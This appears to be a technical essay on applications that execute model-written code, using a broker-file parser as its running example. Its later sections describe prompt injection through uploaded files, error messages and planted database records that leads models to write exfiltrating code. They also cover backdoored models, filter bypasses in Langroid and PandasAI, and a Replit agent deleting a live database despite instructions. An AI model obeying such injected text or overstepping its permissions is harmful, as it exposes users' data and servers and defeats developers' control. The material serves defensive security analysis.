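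Neither result shows how often several programs return the same wrong answer, which can make a vote fail. Using different models should help, but perhaps not much with dates, since Scanferla had trouble with them on several models. In *Improvised Software*, he plans what he calls "double-entry implementation", in which the model writes a function twice and has to correct itself if the results differ, but he hasn't reported any results. Developers who want to rely on voting should therefore count how often the majority is wrong on their own files, rather than how often a single parser is.

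Disagreement between parsers may be more useful than the majority's answer. If one returns 4 March and two return 3 April, the harness can show the user the original row and ask which date is right. It should ask the same question when all three agree but every date in the file allows both readings. A few lines of shipped code can detect such a file, and the developers can test that code before release.

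## Can the generated program be kept, replayed and reused?

A harness can save a generated program instead of discarding it. The saved copy is an artefact, although it didn't exist before the user's request. Developers can use it to find out what went wrong in an earlier run, or reuse it for later users instead of asking the model for a new program.

### What a record has to hold

Suppose a user complains in October about a table from March. To reconstruct that run, the trades app's developers need more than the parser.

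| Item | In the trades app | What the developers can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Program text | The parser | Which line caused the error |
| Prompt and context | Instructions, function descriptions, first 20 lines of the file | Whether the model had the information it needed |
| Model identifier | Exact version and settings | Whether the fault began with a new model |
| Library versions | Python and its packages | Whether the same text would behave differently today |
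| Input | The whole file | How the parser treated a particular row |
| Results of outside calls | An exchange rate, if the parser requests one | What the service returned in March |
| Permissions | Read access to one file, no network | What else the program could have touched |
| Effects | The table the user received | What somebody has to correct |

A generated program can be replayed without a recording of every step the computer took. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) explains that record-and-replay tools rely on most of a program's execution being deterministic. They log only what the program can't compute itself, such as outside inputs, and supply the same values during the replay. For example, a parser that reads one file and doesn't use the network, the clock or random numbers can be replayed from its source code, the file and the same library versions. The model's randomness doesn't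 affect the replay, because the code it generated is already saved.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) also argues that the record should show why the process accepted a result, and that tracing the result doesn't require repeating the model's sampling. For the trades app, this means saving the version of the column check, its verdict and any failed attempts.

### Rerunning a program or generating a new one

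The developers can rerun the saved parser on the saved file to see what the parser did for that user. To learn how likely the app is to repeat the mistake, they can send the saved prompt to the model many times and count how many of the resulting parsers are wrong.

NovaFabric, an experimental system that records agent runs, has four replay modes, which Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, describes:

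| Mode | What it does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | Executes nothing and reconstructs the timeline | What happened? |
| Mocked | Reruns the application with the model's saved responses | Does the fixed code still behave the same way? |
| Exact | Calls the same model again in the same environment | Does the run repeat? |
| Semantic | Calls a model that may be different and compares the meaning of the outputs | Would a new model do as well? |

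In mocked mode, NovaFabric replaced the model's responses with saved ones but not the tools' responses, so the programs called live tools. Only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion. Live calls are unreliable, and some are dangerous to repeat. If a program sends a payment, rerunning it will send the payment again unless the harness intercepts the call and returns the old result.

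Developers can also rerun part of an application with new code. Chawla and Koul (2026) call this cut-point replay in *Chronicle* and demonstrate it with six small incidents they built. In one, a customer asks to sell about $1,000 of shares, but the order tool sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The test gives the model's recorded request to the current version of the tool. The test fails with the original tool and passes once the tool limits order size. A test that also replays the tool's recorded result can't check the fix, because it returns the bad sale whatever the new code does.

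Cut-point tests gave the right verdict on all six incidents. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together and used simulated models, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how many faults it would find in practice. The method suits the trades app well, because the developers can give the harness the faulty March parser as though the model had just written it and test whether a new output contract rejects the table.

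### What current logs leave out

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording token counts but makes recording the messages sent to the model opt-in. A harness that follows the defaults might therefore record that a model wrote 180 tokens without keeping the program. An older version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, gives privacy as one reason for letting developers turn off the recording of prompts and responses.

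Records often omit permissions too. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that the standard's fields identify which agent ran, but not who authorised it or under what limits. Shah (2026), in *Stacking On Quicksand*, describes a hobby project that saves each expression with its result, context, status and time. The record shown there has no model identifier or library versions, so a reader couldn't tell from it whether a change in results came from a new model.

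The step log in smolagents can be incomplete because it is also the agent's working memory. Hugging Face's *Manage your agent's memory* shows developers how to delete old screenshots from it to save tokens. A developer who needs a full record would need to keep a separate copy.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven commercial and open-source tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that could prove a stored trace was unaltered or reconstruct a run from a sealed record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili chose these criteria and developed NovaFabric, a competing system. NovaFabric seals its records, but whoever holds the signing key can sign a false one.

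Even a detailed log may not reveal the cause of a failure. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of failures in systems with several agents. The best of three early methods tested on it found the responsible step in 14.2% of cases. A saved parser should be easier to investigate, because a developer can run it one line at a time.

### Storage and privacy

Generated programs take up little space. A million programs of five kilobytes each would fill five gigabytes. The harder problem is that the records may contain personal data. The prompt includes the first lines of the user's file, and the parser may repeat some of them. If a broker puts the customer's name above the table, for example, the model might write a parser that skips the line beginning "Account of M. Weber".

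Chawla and Koul remove sensitive values before saving anything, while keeping the structure that their tests need. This is difficult when the sensitive value is also evidence of a bug. If the app replaces 03/04/2026 with an invented date such as 03/25/2026, the developers can no longer reproduce an error that confuses day and month. Automatic removal can also miss sensitive values. After its rules were repaired, NovaFabric's scanner found all 14 types of planted passwords and keys, but its signed report can't prove that no other secret remains.

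Anthropic suggests replacing personal data with placeholders before it reaches the model, and restoring the real values when the program passes them to another service. The prompt and program then never contain the originals. The trades app could do this with names and account numbers and leave the dates unchanged.

The app could also save the parser and a hash of the file, then delete the file. A user who complains can upload the file again, and the hash confirms that it is the same one. This protects privacy well, but only the user can start an investigation, and only if they still have the file. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for most apps that tabulate a user's own data, though an app with a legal duty to keep logs may not have this choice.

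### Forty parsers for 10,000 uploads

Suppose the trades app receives 10,000 files in 40 broker formats, with 250 files in each. If it saves the first parser for each format and reuses it, it needs 40 parsers instead of 10,000. The harness can recognise a format by a key:

```
key = hash(header_row, separator, encoding,
           prompt_version, library_versions)
parser = cache.get(key)
if parser is None:
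    parser = generate_and_check(file)
    cache.put(key, parser)
```

The key includes the prompt version because a new prompt may ask for different columns. It leaves out the model version, so a working parser stays in use when the provider replaces the model.

| | New parser for every file | One parser per format |
|---|---|---|
| Parsers generated | 10,000 | 40 |
| Time to read them all, at two minutes each | 333 hours | 80 minutes |
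| Average number of wrong tables, if 5% of parsers are wrong | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of no wrong tables | Practically none | 13% |
| Chance of 1,000 or more wrong tables | Practically none | 14% |

Caching alone concentrates the wrong tables but doesn't reduce their average number. One bad parser now affects 250 files, or more if the broker is popular. (The table assumes that each parser is right or wrong for every file in its format, independently of the other parsers.) But with only 40 parsers, a developer can read them all, and one correction helps every later user of that broker. If each run's record includes the parser's hash, the developer can also find everyone who received a wrong table.

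The first file in a format now determines the parser for everyone else's files, which is a further risk if that file is hostile. The parser that skips "Account of M. Weber" would also reveal the name to anyone who could view the code. It would probably fail on other people's files, so the harness should test a parser on a second customer's file before relying on it.

Matching requests to saved programs more loosely allows more reuse but causes more mistakes. In *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses*, Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues (2025) tested GenCache, which groups similar requests and has a model write a program that answers them. They had it extract an item and a price limit from each of 10,000 shopping requests. When only the item and price varied, saved programs answered 97.8% of requests, and about 2% of those answers were wrong. When the wording varied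 too, saved programs answered 83.7%, with 7.8% wrong. Given "want a wireless headphone. need it in black", one program returned "it in black" as the item.

When GenCache was told that an answer was wrong, it deleted the program responsible. This lowered these error rates to 0.4% and 4.4%, but the programs then answered fewer requests. In a separate test with a shopping agent, 5.5% of prompts failed because a saved program kept returning the wrong item. Chakraborty and colleagues limit GenCache to actions that users can reverse. For broker files, an exact match on the header row is safer, and a missed match requires only one more generation.

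*Compile Away Uncertainty* (2026) proposes stricter conditions. Its system reuses a program only if the arguments fit, the preconditions hold, the environment is compatible and the earlier validation applies to the new case.

### When a column keeps its name but changes its meaning

Suppose a British broker lists share prices in pounds under the heading "Price". In March it switches to pence, so a share that costs £12.50 now appears as 1250. The header row and the key are still the same, so the harness fetches the old parser. The parser runs without an error and values 100 shares at £125,000 instead of £1,250.

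A contract that compares prices with the market would catch this, but it would probably miss a smaller change. If the broker starts to include its commission in the price, £12.50 might become £12.56, which is within any reasonable tolerance. Every customer of that broker would then get slightly wrong prices until somebody noticed.

Monitoring for changes in structure wouldn't help in either case. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a system that regularly compares live responses from web services with their documented form and flags removed fields and changed types, but the broker's file has the same fields and types as before. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), which studies saved instructions for software projects, warns that outdated instructions may leave no error log to prompt a repair.

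*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) describes a system that extracts the assumptions saved code depends on and tests them directly. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed. Knowing which assumption had failed raised the success rate of a single repair attempt from 10% to 78%. The method leaves full checks of meaning to other tools, and the file gives no way to test the assumption that "the price excludes commission".

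A newly generated parser might not do better. The model could detect that 1250 is too high for that share, especially if the file has a currency column, but there is almost no clue about the commission. The app can still compare old parsers with new ones occasionally. If it generates a second parser for one upload in a hundred, it needs about 100 extra generations for the 10,000 files. But on average, about 100 customers of the British broker would upload a file before the first comparison. Expiry dates limit how long a stale parser stays in use, but they also mean replacing some parsers that still work.

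### From saved code to released software

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process in which a model writes a function once, and the system reuses it only after it passes a security check, a syntax check, a test run and a comparison with known correct outputs. On 400 function-calling tasks, this took 9,600 tokens once, while having the model answer directly took 552 tokens per request. Reuse therefore took fewer tokens in total after about 17 requests. The trades app must generate a parser anyway, so reusing it saves tokens from the second file onward.

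In 16 of the 400 tasks, the function ran without an error but returned wrong values, and only the comparison with known outputs caught the mistake. The trades app can't apply that check to a new format until a user or developer has confirmed a table.

Several of the researchers work for a company, XY.AI Labs, but they also report where reuse fails. On 5,680 invoices with varied layouts and poor scans, a program with fixed text patterns got 20.3% of key fields right, while the model got 80.0% right when it read every invoice. A fixed program that called the model only to extract fields also reached 80.0%. Saved parsers suit CSV files with stable headers much better than scanned statements.

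Anthropic suggests that an agent save working functions for itself. The agent can add a SKILL.md file that explains how to use a function, which creates a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that a model can consult in later tasks.

Research on skills suggests that they need testing. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills that people curated raised three agents' success rates by 18 to 25 percentage points, while skills that the agents wrote themselves lowered those rates by 8 to 12 points. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) found almost no benefit from self-written skills on financial tasks, where the average score was 0.371 with them and 0.366 without any skills. Curated skills raised the average to 0.528 and helped most where they contained validated programs.

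These results don't mean that a person has to write the code. In *Skill∞* (2026), the pass rate was 60.7% with skills that a system had improved automatically and 56.4% with human-curated skills, though the system's own developers made the comparison. The self-written skills in *SkillsBench* are also a poor match for a saved parser, because the agent wrote them before attempting the task. There is much better evidence that a parser works when it has already produced 50 confirmed tables.

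| Stage | What developers regain | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| One-off program with a record | A copy to examine after the run | Some of the user's privacy |
| Cached program | Fixed code that exists before every run except the first | A fresh look at each file |
| Saved function | A stable interface and repeatable tests | Freedom to change its inputs and outputs |
| Reviewed and released function | Code review, signing and an entry in the inventory | Changes without a new release |

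The trades app's developers could promote a parser once its format is common enough to justify a two-hour review. For a broker with 250 uploads, that is about 29 seconds of review per file. They would also have to maintain the parser. A script that runs outside the app needs its own language runtime and packages, as *Agentic Compilation* (2026) emphasises. For a broker with three uploads a year, it is probably enough to cache the parser and ask the user to confirm a few rows.

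An app can still use the model after promotion. *Good to Go* (2026) describes a system that records an agent's first run, turns it into a template and repeats it without the model, with a fallback for failures. Similarly, if a broker renames a column and the trades app's parser fails, the model could write a temporary parser for the app to use until the developers release a new one.

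## How does outside text become code that the application runs?

The harness of the trades app puts the first 20 lines of the user's file into the prompt, and the model writes a parser based on everything the prompt contains. Anyone who can get text into those lines can therefore influence the parser. If the text reads as an instruction and the model follows it against the app's purpose, that is a prompt injection. The text becomes running code in five steps:

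1. Someone outside the application writes text that the harness will later collect.
2. The harness joins this text to its own instructions and sends the model a single prompt.
3. The model follows the outside text and writes a program that does what the text asks, perhaps along with the original task.
4. The harness extracts the program from the reply and passes it to exec().
5. The program runs with the rights of the process that called exec().

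If that process is a web server that can read the database password and every customer's files, the generated program can read them too. Security researchers use the term remote code execution when someone can make another person's computer run code of their choice. An attacker normally needs a bug to do this, such as a server that mishandles an overlong request. Here the attacker doesn't need a bug in the harness, because its developers built it to run what the model returns.

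In *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024), the security company JFrog uses this difference to sort prompt injections. It calls an injection "isolated" if the model can only return text and "integrated" if the application acts on the model's output. An isolated injection might make a chatbot print an insult, while an integrated one in the trades app could give a stranger control of the server.

### Why quotation marks don't help

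Web developers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In SQL injection, an application pastes a visitor's text into a database query, and the database treats part of the text as a command. The reliable remedy is to send the command and the value separately:

```
db.execute("SELECT * FROM trades WHERE broker = ?", [name])
```

The question mark holds a place for the value. Even if "name" contains a complete SQL command, the database only compares it with the entries in the broker column.

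A prompt has no equivalent of the question mark that holds a place for data in a parameterized SQL query. Even if the harness puts the file's lines between two markers and adds an instruction to treat them as data, the model processes the markers and the instruction as text, in the same way as the lines. It may follow the instruction for 999 files and ignore it for the next. Some newer designs avoid the problem by settling the program's plan before a model reads any untrusted data.

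Filters are also harder to write for prompts than for SQL. An application can search a visitor's text for SQL commands, but an attacker who writes to a model doesn't need any. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) points out that a plain English request for the contents of a table can be enough, because the model translates it into a query.

The researchers argue that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to a component that accepts its output without checking it, such as a database or, in the trades app, a Python interpreter, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. They tested seven models in an application where an attacker tried to make an agent send unauthorised web requests, and the models differed substantially in how easily they complied. A more resistant model therefore makes an attack less likely to succeed, but the attack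 remains possible as long as the application runs whatever the model returns.

### Where the text can enter

Outside text enters most directly through the user's own request. On a public website, the user may be an attacker, and the code runs on somebody else's server. If the trades app runs entirely on the user's laptop, a hostile request mostly harms the person who typed it.

With an uploaded file, the attacker and the user are usually different people. Suppose a broker's export has a column for notes, and one note comes from a stranger who transferred a few cents to the account. In the note, the stranger tells the model to write a parser that also sends the file to a certain website. The user uploads the file without reading every cell. If the model complies, the parser still returns a correct table, so the column check passes and the user doesn't notice that the website has received a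 copy of the trades.

Text planted in a database can also take effect later. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an attack from earlier research in which someone adds a record that does nothing when the database stores it. When another user later asks the site's chatbot about job postings, the model reads the record and answers that there are none.

The trades app sends the model only 20 lines, but a hostile note in line 500 can still reach the model through an error message. If an extra semicolon in that line pushes the note into the price column, the parser will try to convert the note to a number and fail. Python's error message quotes the text that it couldn't convert, and the harness adds that message to the next prompt.

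Malicious text may be especially effective when it arrives as the output of an earlier run. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the same malicious text in three ways and counted how often the agents carried out the unwanted action.

| How the text reached the agent | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In a static debugging file | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| In a log from the running software | 35.6% | 57.8% |
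| In an error response to the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

A likely reason is that an agent repairing a program is supposed to act on error messages. General warnings in the prompt did little to prevent the attacks. Explicit rules prevented many of them but also made the agents refuse legitimate work. The percentages don't apply directly to the trades app, because the attacker in the experiment controlled a live service and could write its entire response, whereas a hostile note in the app appears only as a quotation inside Python's own error message.

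A tampered model can write harmful code even when the prompt contains no hostile text. Someone could alter a freely available model so that it adds a harmful line to otherwise correct programs, and then publish the altered copy. Distributing the model in a format such as Safetensors doesn't prevent this. Unlike the older Pickle format, Safetensors can't run code when an application loads the file, but the harmful line still runs if the application passes the model's answers to exec(). JFrog's *Model does not support code execution on load but contains suspicious code* explains this risk with a constructed example and doesn't report an actual incident.

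A model can also invent the name of a software package. Normally a program that imports it fails. But public registries let almost anyone publish a package under an unused name. An attacker can request many programs from the same model, note which invented names recur and publish harmful code under one of them. If the harness installs missing packages automatically, the next program that imports that name will run the attacker's code. Reading the generated program wouldn't reveal the attack, because the harmful code is in the package. Limiting programs to a fixed set of packages, with no way to install more, prevents this attack.

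### What LLMSmith found

Liu, Deng and colleagues searched systematically for paths from a prompt to exec(). They examined 11 frameworks (libraries for building applications around a model) and then tested 51 deployed apps. They presented the work as *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* at CCS, a computer security conference, in October 2024.

The tool LLMSmith works backwards through a framework's source code. It starts with functions that execute code, such as exec() and eval(), and looks for the functions that call them, then for the callers of those functions, until it reaches one that an app developer would use to pass on a user's text. Because LLMSmith analyses only the files along the way, it finished all 11 frameworks in under a minute. PyCG, an existing analysis tool, had no result for LangChain or LlamaIndex after more than 24 hours.

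This method shows which function calls which, but not whether an attacker can control the text that reaches exec(). The researchers therefore checked the 51 chains of calls by hand and found that 44 could be made to run arbitrary code. They reported 20 vulnerabilities: 19 allowed remote code execution, and one let an attacker read and write files. Framework developers confirmed 17 of the 20, and 13 received numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. AutoGPT was the only framework where they found none, because it ran the generated code in a separate container.

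For the second part, Liu and colleagues collected 24 apps whose public source code used the vulnerable functions, and 27 others that seemed to do similar work. Some apps only pretended to run code, and the model made up a convincing output. The researchers identified these by asking for results that a model can't reliably work out without running code, such as the hash of a random string. They then tried to make each remaining app run a harmless system command. If a simple request failed, they used techniques for getting around safeguards. Finally, they tested whether the server could reach the internet and whether they could take lasting control of it.

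Attacks succeeded against 17 of the 51 apps, 16 through code execution and one through SQL injection. In 14 cases the attacks could take full control of the server, and in four of these they could also get administrator rights. Seven of the 16 apps that ran the attackers' code did so without any special technique.

One third is a low estimate for apps that execute code. Only 20 of the 51 apps passed the test for running code, and 16 of those 20 were vulnerable. Many of the others were broken or had no way to run code. But the sample favoured vulnerable apps, because the researchers had selected nearly half of it by searching for functions they knew to be unsafe, so neither figure can be taken as the rate for all applications of this kind.

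The study also shows how one prompt can harm other users. Liu and colleagues used code execution on a local copy of a real app to change the app's source code. The changed app worked normally but recorded the access key of everyone who used it.

These results are dated. The frameworks were versions from 2023 and early 2024, and several of the apps were experiments that their developers had stopped maintaining. But later reports on PandasAI and PraisonAI show that the mistake has persisted.

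### Vanna, PandasAI and PraisonAI

Vanna, one of the 11 frameworks in the study, is a Python library that turns questions into database queries. JFrog's researchers found a more serious problem in its chart feature than in the queries, where they had expected to find one. By default, after running a query, the library sent the model the user's question and the query in a second prompt, asking for Python code to chart the result. It then ran this code with exec().

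JFrog's first attempt failed because the database rejected any model reply to the first prompt that wasn't valid SQL. The researchers got past this by putting their instruction in quoted text inside a valid query. The database treated the text as data, but the library then copied the whole query into the second prompt, where the model followed the instruction.

The LLMSmith study's lead author, Tong Liu, independently found the same weakness, which is one of the 20 vulnerabilities the study reports. Corgea's *vanna vulnerable to remote code execution caused by prompt injection* attributes the weakness to the lack of a sandbox around the generated code. Vanna's maintainer responded by publishing a guide to making installations safer.

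PandasAI lets people ask questions about tables and has a model write Python or SQL to answer them. Liu and colleagues got around its homemade restrictions in 2023. CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) reports that researchers at NVIDIA did so again in versions up to 2.4.3, despite blocked imports and allowlists. The center attributes the flaw to the difficulty of separating code from data. SinaptikAI, which develops PandasAI, added a security setting with three levels and released a sandbox.

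According to VulDB's *Sinaptik AI PandasAI >= 3.0.0 Code Injection (CWE-94)* (March 2026), the next major version, version 3, dropped the old checks on generated code because the project was moving to a Docker sandbox, but left the sandbox off by default. An app with the default settings would then run the model's code directly on its server.

One person made this claim, and VulDB, a vulnerability database, accepted it after moderation. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, adds that SinaptikAI didn't respond when contacted and that a working attack is public. Anyone can check the default because the source code is open. Whether the default counts as a flaw is more debatable. Someone who analyses their own spreadsheet on their own laptop may not need a sandbox, but a public website does, and its developers may not know they have to switch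 the sandbox on.

The clearest recent case is in PraisonAI, a framework for building agents. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-61447* (2026), published on 11 July, describes a function that ran the model's Python code without examining its structure, restricting its imports or using a sandbox. An attacker could use prompt injection to steal the passwords and keys in the server's environment, or to run any other code. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10 and affects versions before 1.6.78. NixOS's *PraisonAI before 1.6.78 Remote Code Execution via CodeAgent* lists an advisory from the vendor, so the vendor has acknowledged this flaw, unlike the one reported in PandasAI 3.

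| Case | Confirmation | Maker's response | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanna (2024) | Two independent discoveries | Hardening guide | Demonstrations by researchers |
| PandasAI up to 2.4.3 (2025) | NVIDIA's tests, published by CERT Coordination Center | New settings and a sandbox | None known at publication |
| PandasAI 3 (2026) | One submitter, accepted by VulDB | None | Public attack code, no reported victim |
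| PraisonAI before 1.6.78 (2026) | Vendor advisory | Version 1.6.78 | No reported victim |

A severity score describes how much damage an attack could do, not whether anyone has attempted one. GCVE's *Prompt Injection in "ask" API with visualization leads to RCE* (2024) includes a rating from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists only a proof of concept for Vanna. Arawa's *CVE-2024-12366* (2025) shows a rating of "none" for exploitation of the older PandasAI flaw. Each rating dates from the day its flaw became public, so it can't rule out later attacks. Such attacks may also leave no trace in an application that discards its programs.

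### Damage without an attacker

A generated program can also destroy or expose data by mistake. In the text editor that Del Vecchio and colleagues built, for example, the first "Open" function would have discarded any unsaved work, although nobody had tampered with the request.

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of an app he was building, although he had told it to make no further changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable. Lemkin's instruction was only text in a prompt, which the model could fail to follow. A database account without permission to delete anything would have blocked the command, whatever the model wrote.

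A query that exposes data can be harder to notice than one that deletes it. Suppose the trades app stores all its customers' trades in one database and a model writes the queries. If a query leaves out the condition that limits the results to the current customer, it runs without an error and returns other customers' trades, and a total calculated from them may look plausible.

Mistakes like these become likely when an application runs enough programs. If one program in 100,000 deletes or exposes data by mistake, a million programs will cause ten such accidents on average. A filter that searches prompts and uploaded files for hostile instructions can't prevent these accidents, because hostile instructions don't cause them.

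## Can generated code be checked before it runs?

In the trades app, the harness has the complete parser as a string before it calls exec(), so it can first run a checker on the parser and request another from the model if the checker rejects it. Checkers differ greatly in what they establish by accepting a program. The table applies six of them to two bad parsers. The first sends the trades to a website, as a stranger's note in the file instructs, and the second misreads 4 March as 3 April.

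| Method | What acceptance establishes | Stops the parser that sends the trades away? | Stops the parser that misreads the date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword denylist | The text contains none of the listed words | Only if it uses a listed word | No |
| Syntax allowlist | The program uses only listed constructs and functions | Yes, if no listed function can reach the network | No |
| Static analyser | None of the tool's rules matched | Only if a rule covers it | No |
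| Second model as reviewer | The model found no fault this time | Often | Sometimes |
| Types that track permissions | The program can use only the permissions the harness grants | Yes, if the harness grants no network access | No |
| Machine-checked proof | The program has a stated property | Yes, if the property rules it out | Only if somebody has specified the date order |

The checks are listed roughly from weak to strong. But a tight allowlist guarantees more than an analyser or a second model, because they can only report the faults they find.

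### Three flaws in Langroid

A denylist is the easiest check to write. The harness searches the program for words such as "import" or "eval" and rejects any program that contains one. But a Python program can call the same function in many ways, and can even assemble the function's name from pieces while it runs. An attacker can get past the denylist by finding one way that the developer missed.

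Langroid, a framework for building applications around language models, has needed three rounds of repairs in this area. Its TableChatAgent answers questions about a table by having a model write an expression for pandas, a Python library for tabular data, and then evaluating the expression.

The first flaw, CVE-2025-46724, came from assuming that the expression would always be a calculation on the table. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-381* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, anyone who could prompt the model could make it write an expression that ran system commands. Version 0.53.15 cleaned the input by default, but only against "the most common attack vectors".

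OSV's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026) describes how an attacker could bypass that repair. One check returned False for invalid input instead of raising an error, so failing it didn't stop the expression from running. The filter also had an allowlist of table methods, but it didn't restrict the special attributes that lead from Python objects to the interpreter's internals. An attacker could start from a permitted method and work through those attributes towards eval(). Version 0.59.32 fixed this in February 2026.

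The third flaw, CVE-2026-54769, followed in July. When Langroid ran an expression with the full_eval option, it gave Python's eval() an empty dictionary of local names, which was meant to leave the expression with nothing dangerous to call. But Python also looks for names in a global dictionary, where it adds its built-in functions unless the caller prevents it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026) attributes the flaw to "an incomplete understanding of Python's execution model" and gives it the maximum severity of 10. Version 0.65.2 fixes it.

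No actual attack appears in these records, and failures in one framework don't prove that every filter fails. But researchers also broke PandasAI's homemade restrictions twice. In both projects, the safety of a short check depended on details of Python that experienced developers got wrong.

### Why no checker is right about every program

A theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits what any checker could do in place of these filters. It covers every property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

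The reasoning is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for the question "Does this program ever send anything over the network?" Take any program p that doesn't use the network, and put it inside a new one:

```
def q():
    p()
    send("finished")
```

The new program, q, sends a message only if p finishes. By checking q, the perfect checker would therefore reveal whether p ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

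This doesn't make individual programs undecidable. A tool can easily establish that the seven-line German parser sends nothing. But every checker will sometimes accept a harmful program, reject a harmless one or fail to give an answer. The harness could set a time limit and run q for ten seconds with a fake network, but it would learn about only one input, and it would have to run the program before checking it.

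A restricted language avoids the problem by changing the question. Whether a program's text contains a call to send() is easy to decide. If the language has no other way to reach the network, a program without that call can't send anything, and the checker doesn't have to predict how the program will behave. The price is that the checker also rejects some harmless programs, such as this one:

```
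if 1 + 1 == 3:
    send(trades)
```

The condition is never true, so the program never sends the trades, but the checker still rejects it. A human programmer might resent rewriting harmless code, but when a model writes the code at run time, the harness can request another version.

### How STELP checks and rebuilds a program

STELP, the execution engine from Capital One, applies this idea to Python. Shinde and colleagues describe four main steps:

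1. STELP parses the program into a syntax tree, which represents the code as nested parts. In "x = 1 + 3", for example, an assignment contains an addition, which contains two numbers.
2. It compares the tree with a grammar that the developers have permitted. They choose which statements, functions and packages a program may use and how deeply it may nest its loops.
3. It rebuilds the program with the same logic and additional controls, such as a time limit for each call to an outside tool.
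4. It executes the rebuilt program one statement at a time and applies the controls as it goes.

If STELP stops a program, a second model turns the technical error into advice for the model that wrote the code. In a test with Llama 3.3, 90.2% of the samples took fewer than two retries to repair, but about 8% took more than ten.

To test STELP's safety, Shinde and colleagues used the 164 small functions in HumanEval as safe samples. They had a model insert faults such as endless loops and attempts to read a password file, and people removed the unsuitable results, which left 470 unsafe samples. STELP blocked all 470 and allowed 98.1% of the safe ones. CodeShield, a static analyser from Meta, blocked 68% of the unsafe samples and allowed 93% of the safe ones. STELP added a median of 0.19 milliseconds to a program's running time, with a mean of 4.93 milliseconds and a maximum of 520. Even the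 maximum is short compared with the time a model often needs to write a program.

Zero misses in 470 is a good result, but the test was favourable to STELP. The researchers built the test set themselves and set STELP's permissions by hand to the minimum that the safe samples needed. HumanEval functions mostly calculate something from their arguments, so a program that opens a file or imports a network package is easy to recognise, and most of the blocks came from such calls and imports. The samples contain ordinary faults that a model inserted on request, and nobody wrote them to get past STELP, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle the kind of attack that defeated Langroid.

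The trades parser would be harder to fit into a minimal grammar because it calls open(). Once open() is on the allowlist, a harmful parser can use it to try to open other files. The developers could avoid this by having the harness read the file and pass only its text to the parser, which would then need no file functions.

Shinde and colleagues also report that STELP gave the same output as ordinary Python for all 361 programs in another test, but they had selected those programs because they were compatible with STELP's permissions. The result is evidence that STELP rebuilds programs faithfully, but not that it can run most of the programs an application might need.

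Some of STELP's checks also happen only after the program has started running. In one example, a program searches Wikipedia, adds something to a database and then tries to open a network connection. STELP forbids the connection but stops the program only when it reaches that line, after the database has changed. STELP also relies on a time limit to catch deadlocks and some endless loops.

### What static analysers miss

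Static analysers look for known kinds of fault without restricting the language. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, tried to measure how much these tools miss in code written by models. They gave each of seven models 500 security-related programming tasks and examined the resulting 3,500 programs with COBALT, a tool from their own company. COBALT finds suspicious passages by matching patterns. Where it can, it then expresses the suspected fault as a formula and passes it to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make the formula true.

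A typical fault occurs when a C program calculates how much memory to reserve for n four-byte numbers. If the calculation uses 32 bits, the computer keeps only the remainder after division by 2³². For n = 2³⁰ + 1, the correct size is 2³² + 4 bytes, so the program reserves four bytes, enough for one number, and may then write more than a billion numbers there. Z3 finds such an n, which proves that the calculation can go wrong.

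COBALT reported a fault in 55.8% of the programs, and Z3 supplied a concrete value for 1,055 findings. Blain and Noiseux compared other tools on an older set of 250 programs with 90 proven flaws. Six widely used analysers missed 88 of the flaws. They didn't find the arithmetic error in the other two cases either, and flagged that code only because it also used a text function known to be unsafe.

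"Proven" here means that the proof covers the formula, not the whole program. Most current computers calculate memory sizes with 64 bits, so the n in the example wouldn't cause an overflow on them. Blain and Noiseux confirmed six of seven selected flaws by exploiting them in test programs. But they sell the tool that defined the flaws, and they don't report how often it raises a false alarm on sound code. The 88 misses are strong evidence that analysers miss one kind of arithmetic error, mostly in C, but they don't measure how often analysers fail in general. Python's integers don't overflow, so the trades parser can't make this mistake.

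### Asking a second model

A language model can review a program without a rule for each kind of fault. Blain and Noiseux gave 89 of the programs proven to be flawed back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 (79%) as flawed. GPT-4o caught 12 of its 18, and Mistral Large caught all 17 of its own. Telling the models in advance to write secure code had lowered the share of flawed programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, so a separate review seems to help much more.

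However, every program in that review was flawed, so a model that flagged every program would have scored 100%. In a live application, most programs are probably sound. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) cites earlier research in which model judges marked correct code as non-compliant.

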